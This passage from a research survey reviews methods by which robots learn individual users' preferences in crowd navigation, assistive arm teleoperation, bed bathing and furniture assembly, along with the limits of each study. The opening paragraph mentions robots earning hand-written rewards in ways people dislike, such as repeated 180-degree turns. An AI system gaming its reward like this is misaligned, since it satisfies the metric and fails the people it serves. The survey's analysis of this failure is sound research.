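A parked robot needs only one good position, but a moving robot must keep choosing its distance, speed and side as people move around it. Many earlier navigation systems used a hand-written reward. A typical one gives +1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and a smaller penalty for coming within 20 cm of a person. Wang, Wang and Min (2022) point out in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* that robots can earn such rewards in ways people dislike, such as repeatedly turning 180 degrees to keep clear of someone.

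The FAPL method learns its reward from pairwise comparisons. A simulated robot first explores a crowd and is rewarded for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. The researchers also record 500 demonstrations by steering the robot with a keyboard. Human raters then compare clips of about 15 seconds from both sources. The method doesn't assume the demonstrations are better, so raters can reject a clumsy one. The researchers fit a neural network reward to these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, and the robot learns a policy that earns a high reward.

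Ten students or professionals in robotics supplied the 1,500 comparisons. They could call a pair of clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each. The resulting reward pools the preferences of ten people who already knew a good deal about robots.

FAPL's question selection could also cause trouble when raters disagree. It picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict with the current reward model, meaning those predicted to split close to 50:50. If half the raters want a wide pass and half want a quick one, a pair comparing the two stays near 50:50, and FAPL may keep asking about it. The information-gain rule in the banana study was designed to avoid this problem.

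In simulations with 15 pedestrians, the FAPL robot was uncomfortably close to someone 4.8% of the time. The best method with a hand-written reward was too close 25.1% of the time and took longer to reach the goal (38.7 seconds, compared with 34.1 for FAPL). But "uncomfortably close" meant within 30 cm for every simulated pedestrian, so the test measures whether the robot respects a common minimum distance and cannot show whether it suits people who want more room.

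Wang and colleagues then had ten participants, with an average age of about 22, walk around a real robot and rate its comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5. They compared FAPL with a hand-written reward and with a simpler version of preference learning. Participants who were within 60 cm of the robot for more than two seconds clearly preferred FAPL. Among those who kept further away, comfort ratings differed much less between the methods, and the researchers suggest that they had too little contact with the robot to judge.

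In interviews, one participant liked that the robot turned right early to leave enough space, and another liked that it went left around the crowd at the start. These comments suggest that people value early, predictable movement, perhaps more than they value passing on a particular side. But the comments can't show how widely people differ, and the researchers did not report each person's ratings. A robot that delighted eight people and frightened two could have the same average rating as one that all ten found fairly comfortable. It is also unclear from the paper whether any of the ten raters were among the ten participants.

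### A rule in place of raters

Human comparisons are expensive, and one way to save money is to let a program answer. A scripted user is a program that answers preference questions by a fixed rule, in place of a person. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, used one to label 2,000 pairs of simulated clips for a robot in a crowd. The rule works in this order:

1. If only one clip contains a collision, the other clip wins with probability 0.9.
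2. Otherwise, the clip in which the robot gets further towards its goal wins with probability 0.7.
3. The program then adjusts the second probability slightly if the robot enters the danger zone around pedestrians more often in one clip than in the other.

The adjustment is 0.1 × tanh(difference in risk), where the difference is at most 1. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the adjustment never exceeds 0.08, and the probability in step 2 never falls below about 0.62. The program therefore ranks a clip with slightly more progress higher even if the robot repeatedly enters people's space. The first step encodes a safety limit that nearly everyone shares, but the second and third encode the designers' own debatable opinion that any gain in progress matters more than personal space.

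Chen and colleagues see the subjectivity of human annotators as a source of bias in the reward, and use the fixed rule to reduce that bias. But if annotators want different things, the rule only replaces their preferences with the designers'.

The researchers compared the scripted labels with a reward learned from human labels, using three standard algorithms that train a policy from stored recordings. These are the shares of 500 simulated runs in which the robot reached its goal:

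| Training algorithm | Human labels | Scripted labels |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 62.2% | 90.6% |

The first difference is only seven runs and could easily be chance, but the other two are large. However, the scripted labels had an advantage, because the script rewards progress without collisions and the test counts arrivals without collisions. Human raters may have given up some speed or certainty of arrival for behaviour that looked more considerate, and none of the measures cover how considerate the behaviour looked. The only test with real people was a demonstration in which a small robot avoided five pedestrians. Nobody rated its behaviour, so there are no results for individuals.

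### One policy with adjustable priorities

FAPL and SPLC each produce one behaviour for everyone. A steerable policy is a single trained policy whose behaviour users can shift towards their own priorities without retraining. de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, built one for a wheeled robot that passes a single person. At each step, the robot receives a vector of rewards, which is a list with a separate number for each objective, and the user's weights turn the list into a total:

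total reward = core + w₁ × demonstration + w₂ × distance + w₃ × efficiency

The core covers progress towards the goal and a penalty of 1,000 for a collision. The core always counts in full, so no user can switch off collision avoidance. The three weights add up to 1, so a user who raises one must lower another.

The other objectives are penalties from 0 to 10 per step, with five steps per second. The efficiency penalty is 10 for every step of the trip. The distance penalty is zero when the robot is more than 2 m from the person, about 3.5 at 1 m and about 7.8 at 0.5 m. The demonstration penalty decreases as the robot's movement gets closer to an example trajectory.

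For a simple case, set the demonstration weight to zero. Suppose that a direct path takes 40 steps, 10 of them at 1 m from the person, while a detour takes 50 steps and never comes within 2 m. The core reward is the same for both, because it depends only on where the robot starts and ends. If w is the weight on distance, the costs are:

- direct path: 400 × (1 − w) + 35 × w
- detour: 500 × (1 − w)

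The detour is the better path when w is above roughly 0.74, so the same policy takes the detour for a user with a weight of 0.9 and the direct path for a user with a weight of 0.5.

The researchers give the policy the weights as an input, along with the goal, the person's position and a laser scan of the surroundings. They vary the weights throughout training. The rewards for each objective don't depend on the weights, so the robot can reuse each experience many times. For example, a close pass recorded under one set of weights can be scored again for someone with different priorities. A part of the network called the critic estimates future reward separately for each objective, which helps the policy cover the whole range of weights. The researchers tested 33 combinations in simulation and ran the policy on two real robots. They report that its behaviour followed the weights.

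The researchers, not a user, designed the demonstration for this system. In it, the robot approaches the person, circles them clockwise at 1 m and then heads for the goal. They chose this path because it conflicts with both keeping a distance and saving time, which made its effect easy to see. To turn it into a reward, they trained a policy to copy the path, added increasing amounts of random movement, and ranked the noisier copies lower, so nobody had to compare clips. This shows that designers can add a demonstrated style as another adjustable objective, but it provides no evidence about which styles people want.

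### Finding a user's weights

Few people know whether their weight on distance is 0.5 or 0.9, so a steerable robot needs another way to find out. *Promptable Behaviors* (2024), by Hwang and colleagues, used demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories, and instructions in ordinary language. According to de Heuvel and colleagues, the robot estimates the weights that best represent a user's input, then follows a policy trained on several objectives.

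Someone who prefers the detour to the direct path has a weight above 0.74, if they answer without error. If they then choose the direct path over a longer detour of 60 steps, which is worth taking only if the weight is above 0.85, their weight lies between 0.74 and 0.85. Each comparison rules out only part of the range. A demonstration can narrow it faster if the person can steer the robot well enough. An instruction such as "keep well away from me" takes the least effort but doesn't contain a number, so some model has to supply one.

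Reducing a demonstration to weights can also lose information. de Heuvel and colleagues made the demonstration an objective of its own because a person's path may have details that none of the listed objectives measures. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness. They note that *Promptable Behaviors* uses the same weights in all surroundings, whereas a person may accept a fast robot in the living room but not in a crowded kitchen.

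Their system uses language models in three stages. A model that can interpret images describes what the robot's camera sees, including the type of room, the lighting, the objects and whether anyone is present. A language model turns the user's request into a rule for that kind of situation and stores it in a list that the user can read and edit. Another language model then uses the scene description and the stored rules to set four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. A separate steerable policy uses these weights to drive the robot.

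In the user study, twenty-four people looked at pictures of rooms and entered on a screen how they would want a robot to behave there. They then rated the rules and explanations that two language models had produced from their requests. On a seven-point scale, the better model averaged 6.35 for how interpretable its rules were and 5.88 for how understandable its explanations were. But the robot never acted on these participants' weights, so the study did not test whether they would have liked the resulting behaviour.

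The researchers tested the behaviour separately with a Toyota robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs under each condition. When the request was to stay away from people, the robot's average distance from them rose in all three places, for example from 1.42 to 2.01 m in the kitchen, so the weights do change what the robot does.

The same tests also show side effects. In the kitchen, a request for efficiency shortened the average path from 3.26 to 2.96 m, but the average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 m per second. At those averages, the trip takes about 33 seconds instead of 14. The system treats efficiency as a short route, but a user who asks for it may well want the robot out of the way quickly. Comparing two actual runs would have revealed the misunderstanding, which a clear written rule could easily hide.

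### Preferences outside the weights

Weights can express only the differences that the designers included. In the system of de Heuvel and colleagues, the distance penalty doesn't depend on direction, so a robot 1 m behind someone gets the same penalty as one 1 m in front of them. Someone who hates being followed can raise the weight on distance, but then the robot also keeps farther away in front, where they didn't mind it being close. Nor can any distance weight make the robot pass on the left. The four weights of the 2026 system don't cover side or direction either, even if the user plainly asks for one or the other.

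The demonstration objective could cover only one such habit, because the policy learns a single demonstrated pattern. Users can choose how strongly the policy follows that pattern, but they cannot replace it with their own. Designers could add objectives for passing side and for following, but each addition would give the policy a larger range of weights to learn and users more to specify. The method works best when people share the same concerns but weigh them differently.

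The person who sets the weights may also not be the one affected by the result. A shopper in a hurry could ask a supermarket robot for the shortest route, and the robot would then brush past other customers. De Heuvel and colleagues explicitly limit their method to one person, who is both the user and the person being passed. When these are two different people, the system learns how the user wants the robot to behave around others and doesn't take the bystander's own preference into account.

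Adjusting the weights for each passer-by would be difficult with the 2026 system, even if the robot could guess what they want. The system takes almost 10 seconds on average to describe a new scene and more than 3 to calculate the weights. Someone walking at 1.3 m per second covers about 17 m in that time and may already be gone. Meanwhile, the steerable policy keeps reacting to people, but with the previous weights.

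A more practical protection is to treat a minimum distance as a safety limit. If a user of de Heuvel and colleagues' policy sets the distance weight to zero, the reward contains no penalty for passing a few centimetres from someone, as long as the robot does not touch them. The designers could put a minimum distance in the core, where users cannot lower it, and let the weights govern only the space beyond it. They would still be choosing the minimum on behalf of strangers, and a single figure such as 30 cm would suit some of them better than others. To choose it well, designers need to know how much room the more cautious passers-by want, which the average comfort ratings from the FAPL study do not show.

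## Assistive teleoperation: sharing control of a robot arm with its user

In assistive teleoperation, a person steers a robot arm through a simple input device, such as a joystick, while the robot guesses what they are trying to do and helps. Some users have little movement in their own arms and operate a robot arm mounted on their wheelchair. Every push of the joystick gives the robot a clue to the user's goal, whereas a robot passing strangers in a corridor has almost no information about what they want.

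Users need help because their input devices are limited. Setting the position of a robot's hand takes three numbers and setting its angle takes three more, but a joystick supplies only two at a time. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, studied people who steered a fork towards bites of food with a joystick that had three modes, each controlling a different part of the arm's movement. With such a joystick, users have to keep switching modes to bring the fork to the food at the right angle.

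### Guessing the goal and blending the commands

The robot begins with a list of possible goals, such as a glass and a mug, and a starting probability for each. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, set out a method that, in a simple form, works like this:

1. The robot records the path that the user's commands have traced so far.
2. For each goal, it calculates the extra cost of this path: the cost so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, minus the cheapest way to reach the goal from the start.
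3. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that P(goal) is proportional to starting probability × exp(−extra cost).
4. It plans its own movement towards the most likely goal.
5. It blends the two commands: u = (1 − α) · u_user + α · u_robot.

At α = 0 the user has full control, and at α = 1 the robot does. Step 3 uses the noisily rational model from the start of this report, with cost as the negative of reward. Each goal has its own reward function, as in the banana study, but the robot's problem is easier here because all the commands come from one person pursuing one goal, so it can combine them as evidence about that goal.

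Suppose a glass stands 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand and 30 cm to the left, and a mug stands 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right. Both are 50 cm away, and the robot initially treats them as equally likely goals. The user wants the glass, but a jug is in the way, so they first steer 15 cm towards the mug to get round it. Let the cost be 1 for every 10 cm of path. This path adds no extra cost if the goal is the mug, but if it is the glass, 48 cm remain, so the whole trip would be 63 cm instead of 50. The extra cost is 1.3, and exp(−1.3) is 0.27, so the robot's estimate of the probability that the user wants the mug rises to 1 / 1.27, or 79%.

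The robot now plans to move towards the mug at 10 cm per second, going 6 cm to the right and 8 cm forwards each second. The user has cleared the jug and pushes the joystick fully to the left, which also commands 10 cm per second.

| α | Sideways movement per second | Forward movement per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm left | 0 cm |
| 0.5 | 2 cm left | 4 cm |
| 0.8 | 2.8 cm right | 6.4 cm |

At α = 0.8, the hand moves right even when the user pushes the joystick fully left. Above α = 0.625, the user cannot move the hand left until the robot changes its guess.

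How soon that happens depends on what the robot counts as evidence. If it uses the path that the user's commands alone would have traced, one second of pushing left raises the probability that the user wants the glass from 21% to 54%. If it uses the path the hand actually took, it counts its own movement as evidence for the mug, and the mug's probability rises to 87%. Dragan and Srinivasa use the user's inputs, which avoids this problem.

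The robot could also ask the user before committing to an action. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot keeps a probability for each of several reward functions and asks the user to choose between two actions only when the answer is likely to improve its behaviour enough to justify the interruption.

Blending can fail even when the robot correctly guesses the user's goal. If the user steers round the left side of a jug while the robot plans to go round the right, an equal blend can send the arm into the jug. Javdani and colleagues point out that the method combines two separate decisions without checking the resulting action.

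### Which object, which way, and how much help

Users can differ in which object they want, how the arm should reach it or hand it over, and how much of the work the robot should do. A list of goals with one reward each handles the choice of object well. The robot can infer the goal each time, so it doesn't need a personal model of someone who wants the glass today and the mug tomorrow.

The list works much less well for preferences about how the arm should move. Covering every combination of just five objects, three speeds and three handover distances would take 45 entries, and the user's commands provide little evidence for choosing between many of them. For example, the path towards a glass doesn't show how close the arm should later come to the user's face.

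Differences in how people steer can also mislead the robot about which object they want. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some users move one joint at a time, which can produce a roundabout path to any goal. A robot that assumes everyone takes short paths may infer from such a path that the user wants a different object.

No list of this kind can represent how much help a person wants. If the reward depends only on how the arm moves, it is the same whether the user or the robot produced the movement. A designer would have to add a separate term, for example:

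cost = seconds taken + w × seconds in which the robot overrides the user

Suppose strong help finishes a task in 20 seconds and overrides the user for 15 of them, while mild help takes 26 seconds and overrides the user for 3. Mild help has the lower cost for anyone whose w is above 0.5. Two people can want the arm to reach for the same glass by the same route and still need different values of w. A robot could treat w as an adjustable weight, as the steerable policies for navigation do.

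### Whether people prefer the fastest help

Dragan and Srinivasa tested two levels of help with eight students. A system tracked the students' bodies and turned their arm positions into commands, so the study required movements that many users of assistive arms cannot make. The paper does not report any participant with a motor impairment. Each student had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half the tasks, the researchers gave the robot the correct goal. In the other half, the robot treated the closest object as the goal, so it was wrong until the user's input came nearer to the right one.

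The robot's confidence rose as the user approached the object the robot had guessed was the goal. In the timid mode, α rose with confidence, but the robot never took full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

The average task took about 28 seconds. Timid help was faster when the robot guessed wrong. When it guessed right, aggressive help was faster for every student on hard tasks, where the object was at the limit of reach, and about as fast as timid help on easy ones. Overall, aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower, but only because the study was designed to make the robot guess wrong so often. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. This break-even point implies that a mistaken takeover loses about five times as much time as a correct one saves.

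The students mostly preferred the faster mode, but the correlation between the time difference and their preference was only 0.66, so time accounts for about 44% of the variation in preference. On easy tasks where the robot guessed correctly, they were split. Some preferred timid help, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movements in the aggressive mode without noticing that it had taken over.

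People with spinal cord injuries also valued control in a 2011 study by Kim and colleagues. According to Dragan and Srinivasa, they preferred a manual mode to an autonomous one for tasks such as grasping, though both took about the same time. For a complex task in simulation, however, You and Hauser found that users preferred to click on the goal and let the robot do the rest. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the conflict to task difficulty, since autonomy saves much more time on hard tasks. That may well explain the difference in averages, but it can't explain why eight students disagreed about the same easy tasks. In a later article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the amount of help should depend on "even the particulars of the user".

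All these results depend on how the robot helps, and a robot that waits for a confident guess may barely help at all. In the feeding experiment of Javdani and colleagues, a robot of this kind took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to act, and it assisted for only 31% of the time. They proposed that it should instead choose the action with the lowest expected remaining cost:

expected cost of an action = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of reaching that goal after the action

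In the example with the glass and the mug, the robot at first has no information about which one the user wants, but it can safely move 10 cm straight ahead because this shortens the distance to both by 7.6 cm. When the hand is level with the two objects and halfway between them, moving towards either one means moving away from the other, so the robot leaves the decision to the user. In the feeding task, the robot turned the fork and moved it towards all the bites at once. Users said this early help was the most useful because it covered the slowest part of the task.

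An exact solution would also plan for what the robot may learn from the user's future inputs, but this takes too much computation. Javdani and colleagues instead use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, in which the robot plans as if it will know the user's goal after the next step. As a result, the robot never moves against the user just to test a guess about that goal.

With this method, users finished both a grasping task and the feeding task faster and with less use of the joystick than with a robot that predicts first and then blends. They preferred it for feeding, the harder task, but showed no statistically significant preference for it in grasping. An earlier paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), found that users were faster but gave mixed ratings, because they had to give up some control to gain speed. Completion time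 is therefore a poor substitute for asking users how much help they want, at least on tasks they can manage without much trouble.

### Users who cannot demonstrate what they want

So far, the robot has taken the user's commands as a rough guide to the goal. This can give badly wrong results when the user can't produce the motion they want. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. They can't coordinate all the joints, so even their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. A standard algorithm compares this attempt with everything the arm could have done, including carrying the cup without spilling. Since the person didn't choose that, the algorithm infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

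Jonnavittula and Losey call the set of motions that a person can produce their choice set. They put it into the noisily rational model explicitly:

P(demonstration) = exp(β × reward of the demonstration) / sum of exp(β × reward) over the choice set

The choice set affects only the denominator, but it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the robot considers two rewards, equally likely at first. One is the share of coffee spilled, and the other is the negative of that share. With β = 4, the same demonstration leads to these probabilities:

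| Motions that the robot thinks the user can produce | P(user wants the cup upright) after one demonstration | After three identical demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Spill 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Spill 75% or 100% | 73% | 95% |

With the larger set, every further demonstration makes the robot more certain of the wrong goal, so more data increases the harm if the robot has misjudged the person's ability.

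The robot will never know the choice set exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey compare the risks of overestimating and underestimating a person's abilities. They prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates them becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. The proof assumes the user always picks the best motion available to them. Ghosal and colleagues similarly found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

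Waiting for users to reveal their limits takes too long, because people trying to teach a robot rarely show it their worst attempts. If a user can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β is 5, the chance that they turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. The algorithm therefore generates simpler or clumsier versions of what the user did. It adds small random errors, removes some joystick commands, or holds the commands steadier than the user did. It then looks for a reward that ranks the real demonstration above these alternatives. If the alternatives spill more coffee than the user did, the robot infers that the user was trying to keep the cup upright.

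Ten students at Virginia Tech tested the method on a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. The researchers created the limitations artificially. In the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. In another task, the students had to move the arm around an obstacle but could control only the position of the robot's hand. In a third, random noise disturbed the arm while they stacked a marker. After three to five demonstrations of each task, the new method estimated the intended reward more accurately than two alternatives, one that assumed users could produce any motion and one that compared demonstrations only with randomly disturbed copies. The students also rated the new method significantly higher.

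The study shows that a robot can infer what a person intends even when nobody has managed to demonstrate it. It provides little evidence about disabled users, because the students' limits did not come from their own bodies and were the same for everyone. The researchers also knew the intended goals in advance. A person's real limits may vary with fatigue or the time of day, and the method needs settings that may depend on the task. It could also misread a skilled user who tilts the cup on purpose to pour out a little coffee. If the robot isn't considering a reward for pouring a little, it may compare the motion with clumsier alternatives and infer that this person wants the cup upright.

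People can also teach a robot arm by pushing it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes how a person can correct just one part of a movement this way. But people who can't move their own arms can't give this kind of correction, so researchers have turned to spoken feedback.

### Preferences about where and how hard a robot touches

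How a robot arm moves matters most when it touches the user. A robot washing someone in bed may have to reach over their stomach to wipe one of their arms, and it can press on several parts of the body at once. Reducing the force on one part may increase it on another. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the robot learn which parts of the body each user most wants to protect.

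The robot has one objective to follow its wiping path and a separate one for each body part, to keep the force there below a comfort threshold. It ranks these objectives and pursues each one using only movements that don't disturb those ranked above it. For instance, an arm with seven joints can often raise its elbow without moving its hand, so the robot can reduce the force on the stomach while it keeps wiping. When no such movements remain, the robot compromises on the lowest-ranked objectives.

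The user gives feedback in ordinary words. "My stomach hurts a bit" becomes a request for a small decrease in force on the abdomen. The robot then lowers the force threshold, moves away and tries out new rankings in a simulation of the user and the bed. It fills each ranking one place at a time, choosing the objective with the highest total of estimated value and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus leads it to try rankings whose value is uncertain, which would be risky on a real body. The pauses for this search lasted 52 seconds on average at first and fell to about 30 as the estimates improved.

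To set the starting thresholds, Madan and colleagues surveyed 98 adults, of whom 49 reported a disability. Participants imagined a soft home-helper robot and marked where on the body they would accept its touch. The starting threshold for each part is:

0.7 × pain limit × (how often people chose this part / how often they chose the most popular part)

If people choose the stomach half as often as the most popular part, its threshold starts at 35% of the pain limit. But this treats the number of people who accept touch as a measure of how much force each person accepts. Half of people might accept normal pressure on the stomach while the other half want no contact there, and 35% would suit neither group. The pooled reward in the corridor example had the same flaw, but it is less serious here because each user's feedback can correct the threshold.

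In simulated bed baths with three types of user, the robot exceeded the comfort thresholds significantly less often with the learned rankings than with a fixed ranking based on the survey. The fixed ranking sometimes finished faster but was less comfortable. Eight people then took part in a physical trial, with ground coffee as dirt. None had visible mobility limitations, and the researchers asked them to lie still and act as if they did. Participants rated both the robot with learned rankings and one that reordered its priorities only after a force had exceeded its threshold, on a scale from 1 to 5.

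| Method | Wiping performance | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering after a violation | 2.53 | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| PrioriTouch | 3.06 | 4.65 | 4.82 |

Seven of the eight participants preferred PrioriTouch, but the difference in comfort was only 0.17 points, and both methods scored close to the maximum. The largest difference was in how well the robot wiped, so participants may have chosen PrioriTouch for its cleaning as much as for its gentleness. The result does not show that their preferences about touch differed, or that the robot learned those differences.

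Madan and colleagues also checked whether words were the right way to give feedback. Eleven people without mobility limitations tried describing their discomfort and specifying a change in force in newtons. Ten preferred describing their discomfort, which they found significantly less mentally demanding.

### Learning from what users with paralysis say

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, went further and built a set of personal rules from each user's spoken or typed remarks. All ten participants had partial or complete paralysis, from conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury and ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling movement. The participants watched videos of a wheeled robot fetching objects in a kitchen and bringing them to a person. Their preferences concerned the robot's speed, how often it announced what it was doing,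 and how much distance it kept.

Each participant gave their preferences in three ways:

| Method | Average time | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Chose settings for seven situations |
| Pairwise comparisons | Stopped at 30 min | Completed about 41 of 153 comparisons |
| Natural language | 6 min 16 s | Gave comments of 4 to 226 words |

Each comparison took about 44 seconds, so all 153 would have taken almost two hours. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues usually needed three to five seconds. Making comparisons can therefore be exhausting for the people an assistive robot is meant to serve, even if it is easy for paid raters.

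Natural language involved less workload than pairwise comparisons on every measure. It took two minutes longer than the questionnaire but was less demanding mentally and physically, so here too the fastest method was not the easiest. However, the pairwise procedure asked about every pair. Shankar and colleagues argue that even a method that picks the most informative questions would ask too many, but they did not test one.

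To turn comments into rules, a language model first relates them to the person's physical and psychological needs, using a standard framework from occupational therapy. It then writes a default for each setting, with exceptions and reasons. Under one rule, the robot stays at a medium distance by default but keeps farther away when it approaches the user's side, because the user felt uncomfortable with it there. The model converts the rules into a decision tree for each setting, which a robot can follow exactly. The system produces ten versions, and a second language model picks the one with the fewest structural faults, such as a branch that leads nowhere. If every version has faults, a person has to review the result.

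This approach suits preferences about how a robot should behave, which a list of goals represents badly. A tree can also make one person's preferences depend on the situation, so the robot need not treat it as noise when the person wants different things at the doorway and at the table. The trees in this study did not cover which object the person wanted or how much control they wanted to keep, but users could presumably comment on both.

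Participants largely agreed that the settings in their own rules were appropriate, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what the users had asked for. Expert review becomes expensive if every user has an individual policy. The robot never carried out the rules, so participants were judging a plan they had not experienced. Someone who approves of a "medium" distance on paper may find it too close when a real arm reaches towards their face. The researchers also did not compare the resulting behaviour with what the questionnaire would have produced, so the study shows that talking is easier than making comparisons, but not that it gives a more accurate picture of what people want.

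The method also requires users to speak or type. The speech recogniser made minor errors when participants slurred their words mildly, and the language model coped with these, but the study included nobody with more severe speech difficulties. Some people with such difficulties communicate by choosing from a small set of words or symbols, so their options are limited in language just as they are with a joystick. If a device offers only "stop", "slower" and "OK", a user who chooses "slower" may mean "further away". A robot that has the list of available words could keep both interpretations open until it gets more information.

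## Manufacturing: assistants for workers who assemble in different orders

Each step a worker takes when assembling furniture or machinery shows how they like to proceed, so a robot may be able to learn their preferences without a joystick or spoken comments. This is difficult because there are so many possible orders. In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) counted more than 24! orders (about 6 × 10²³) for the 32 connections in one IKEA bookcase.

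The workers' different orders all produce the same bookcase, so a robot that fetches parts only has to predict what the worker will do next, not decide which order is best. If it brings a shelf to someone who is about to join two boards, that person has to wait while it goes back for the right parts, and might have been quicker without it.

### Grouping workers by what they do next

People may use only a few of the possible orders. Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) relied on this in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, which includes a surface-refinishing task. An industrial robot holds a box and turns it to a comfortable position, and a person refinishes one side with a brush. Fifteen people first demonstrated the task by specifying both partners' actions.

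No labels showed which demonstrations belonged together, so the researchers used expectation maximization, an algorithm that alternates between sorting the data into groups and describing each group. Here the description is a table of how likely each action is after the one before it. Their version works like this:

1. Choose a number of groups and fill each group's table with random probabilities.
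2. Put each demonstration in the group whose table gives it the highest probability.
3. Recalculate each table by counting which actions follow which in that group's demonstrations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no demonstration changes group.

A simpler task from an earlier version of the work shows how the sorting corrects itself. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, had 18 people place three screws (P) for a robot to drill (D). Some wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, which gives PPPDDD. Others wanted it to drill each screw immediately, which gives PDPDPD. Suppose the algorithm has put two PDPDPD sequences and one PPPDDD in group 1, and another PPPDDD in group 2. Counting the transitions gives these tables:

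| | P after P | D after P | P after D | D after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2/9 | 7/9 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Group 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the probabilities along PPPDDD gives 0.4% in group 1 and 15% in group 2. The misplaced sequence therefore moves to group 2, which completes the sorting.

A bad random start can still lead to a poor grouping, so in 2014 the researchers ran the algorithm 20 times for each number of groups. To choose the number of groups, they used a score that rewards a good fit but penalises extra groups. On the drilling data, the resulting two groups agreed with an expert's labels 96.5% of the time.

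The robot then learns a reward function for each group using inverse reinforcement learning. With a new worker, it tracks the probability that the worker belongs to each group and can wait while the group is uncertain. In one demonstration, a worker walked right, then turned left. The robot held the box still until the worker's direction was clear, then presented the left side.

In the 2015 experiment, 36 people worked with the robot, and the researchers analysed the answers of 30. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it acted automatically than when they had to command it by voice. The average times were 102.8 seconds with the automatic robot and 107.4 seconds with voice commands, but the difference was not statistically significant. The automatic robot was faster from two positions where people had to work out how to turn the box, but voice commands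 were faster from a position where a few obvious moves were enough.

However, the experimenters assigned each participant four different places to work from and told them which side of the box to refinish. The comfortable position of the box depended on where the person stood, so the same person wanted different things in different rounds. The experiment shows that a robot can infer this kind of hidden context from a person's movements, but it does not show that workers have lasting differences in preference.

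### Two levels of preference in a bookcase

Nemlekar and colleagues recruited 20 people to build a bookcase from 17 parts (long boards, short boards, connectors and shelves), and 18 completed it. Participants saw a picture of the finished bookcase and practised the connections for five minutes. They could assemble the parts in any order, but the researchers asked them to plan a sequence in advance and to build as fast as they could.

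In a task this long, few people follow exactly the same sequence, but many of the differences don't matter to a robot that fetches parts. Two workers who attach the shelves in different orders both need a shelf next. Nemlekar and colleagues therefore separated connecting the parts, which the person has to do, from fetching them, which the robot can do. An event is a run of consecutive connections that need the same set of parts, such as joining all the long and short boards. The order of events is a worker's high-level preference, and the order in which they need the parts within an event is their low-level preference.

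The paper explains the two levels with three users:

| User | Order of events | How they attach a shelf |
|---|---|---|
| A | Boards, then shelves | Boards are already in place |
| B | Shelves, then boards | On one side only, then the next shelf |
| C | Shelves, then boards | On both sides, then the next shelf |

The first level puts B and C together, because both need shelves and boards at the start, while A needs the boards first. The second level separates B from C, because after bringing a shelf, the robot has to wait while B makes two connections or while C makes four. An algorithm that compared only the full sequences would put each user in a separate group and lose the information that B and C need the same parts.

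To compare two sequences, the researchers count the fewest edits that turn one into the other. The usual measure, Levenshtein distance, allows adding, deleting or replacing an item. The researchers allow shifting an item one place into an empty position instead of replacing it. Turning "boards, shelves" into "shelves, boards" then takes three edits: delete the boards, shift the shelves forward and add the boards at the end. Changing both events to different ones takes four. Levenshtein distance would be two in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish people who swap two events from people who share none.

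The algorithm then repeatedly merges the most similar users until the remaining groups are too far apart. It picks the cut-off that makes the groups compact and well separated. This gave three groups for the order of events. Fourteen of the 18 participants shared exactly the same order with someone else, in sets of six, five and three. The set of six joined all the boards, then added the connectors, then the shelves. People who attached all the shelves in one run split into two low-level groups, which differed in the same way as B and C.

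### Predicting the next part

When a new worker starts, the robot converts their actions so far into events and applies Bayes' rule:

P(group) is proportional to (share of the group's members who began this way) × (group's share of all earlier workers)

The size of the group cancels out, so the robot in effect counts the earlier workers who began in the same way and chooses the group with the most of them. It predicts the next event from that group's most likely sequence, uses the same rule to choose a low-level group, and fetches the part that this group would need. If no earlier worker began this way, every group scores zero and the robot has to guess.

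The researchers tested the predictions by leaving out one participant at a time and learning the groups from the other 17.

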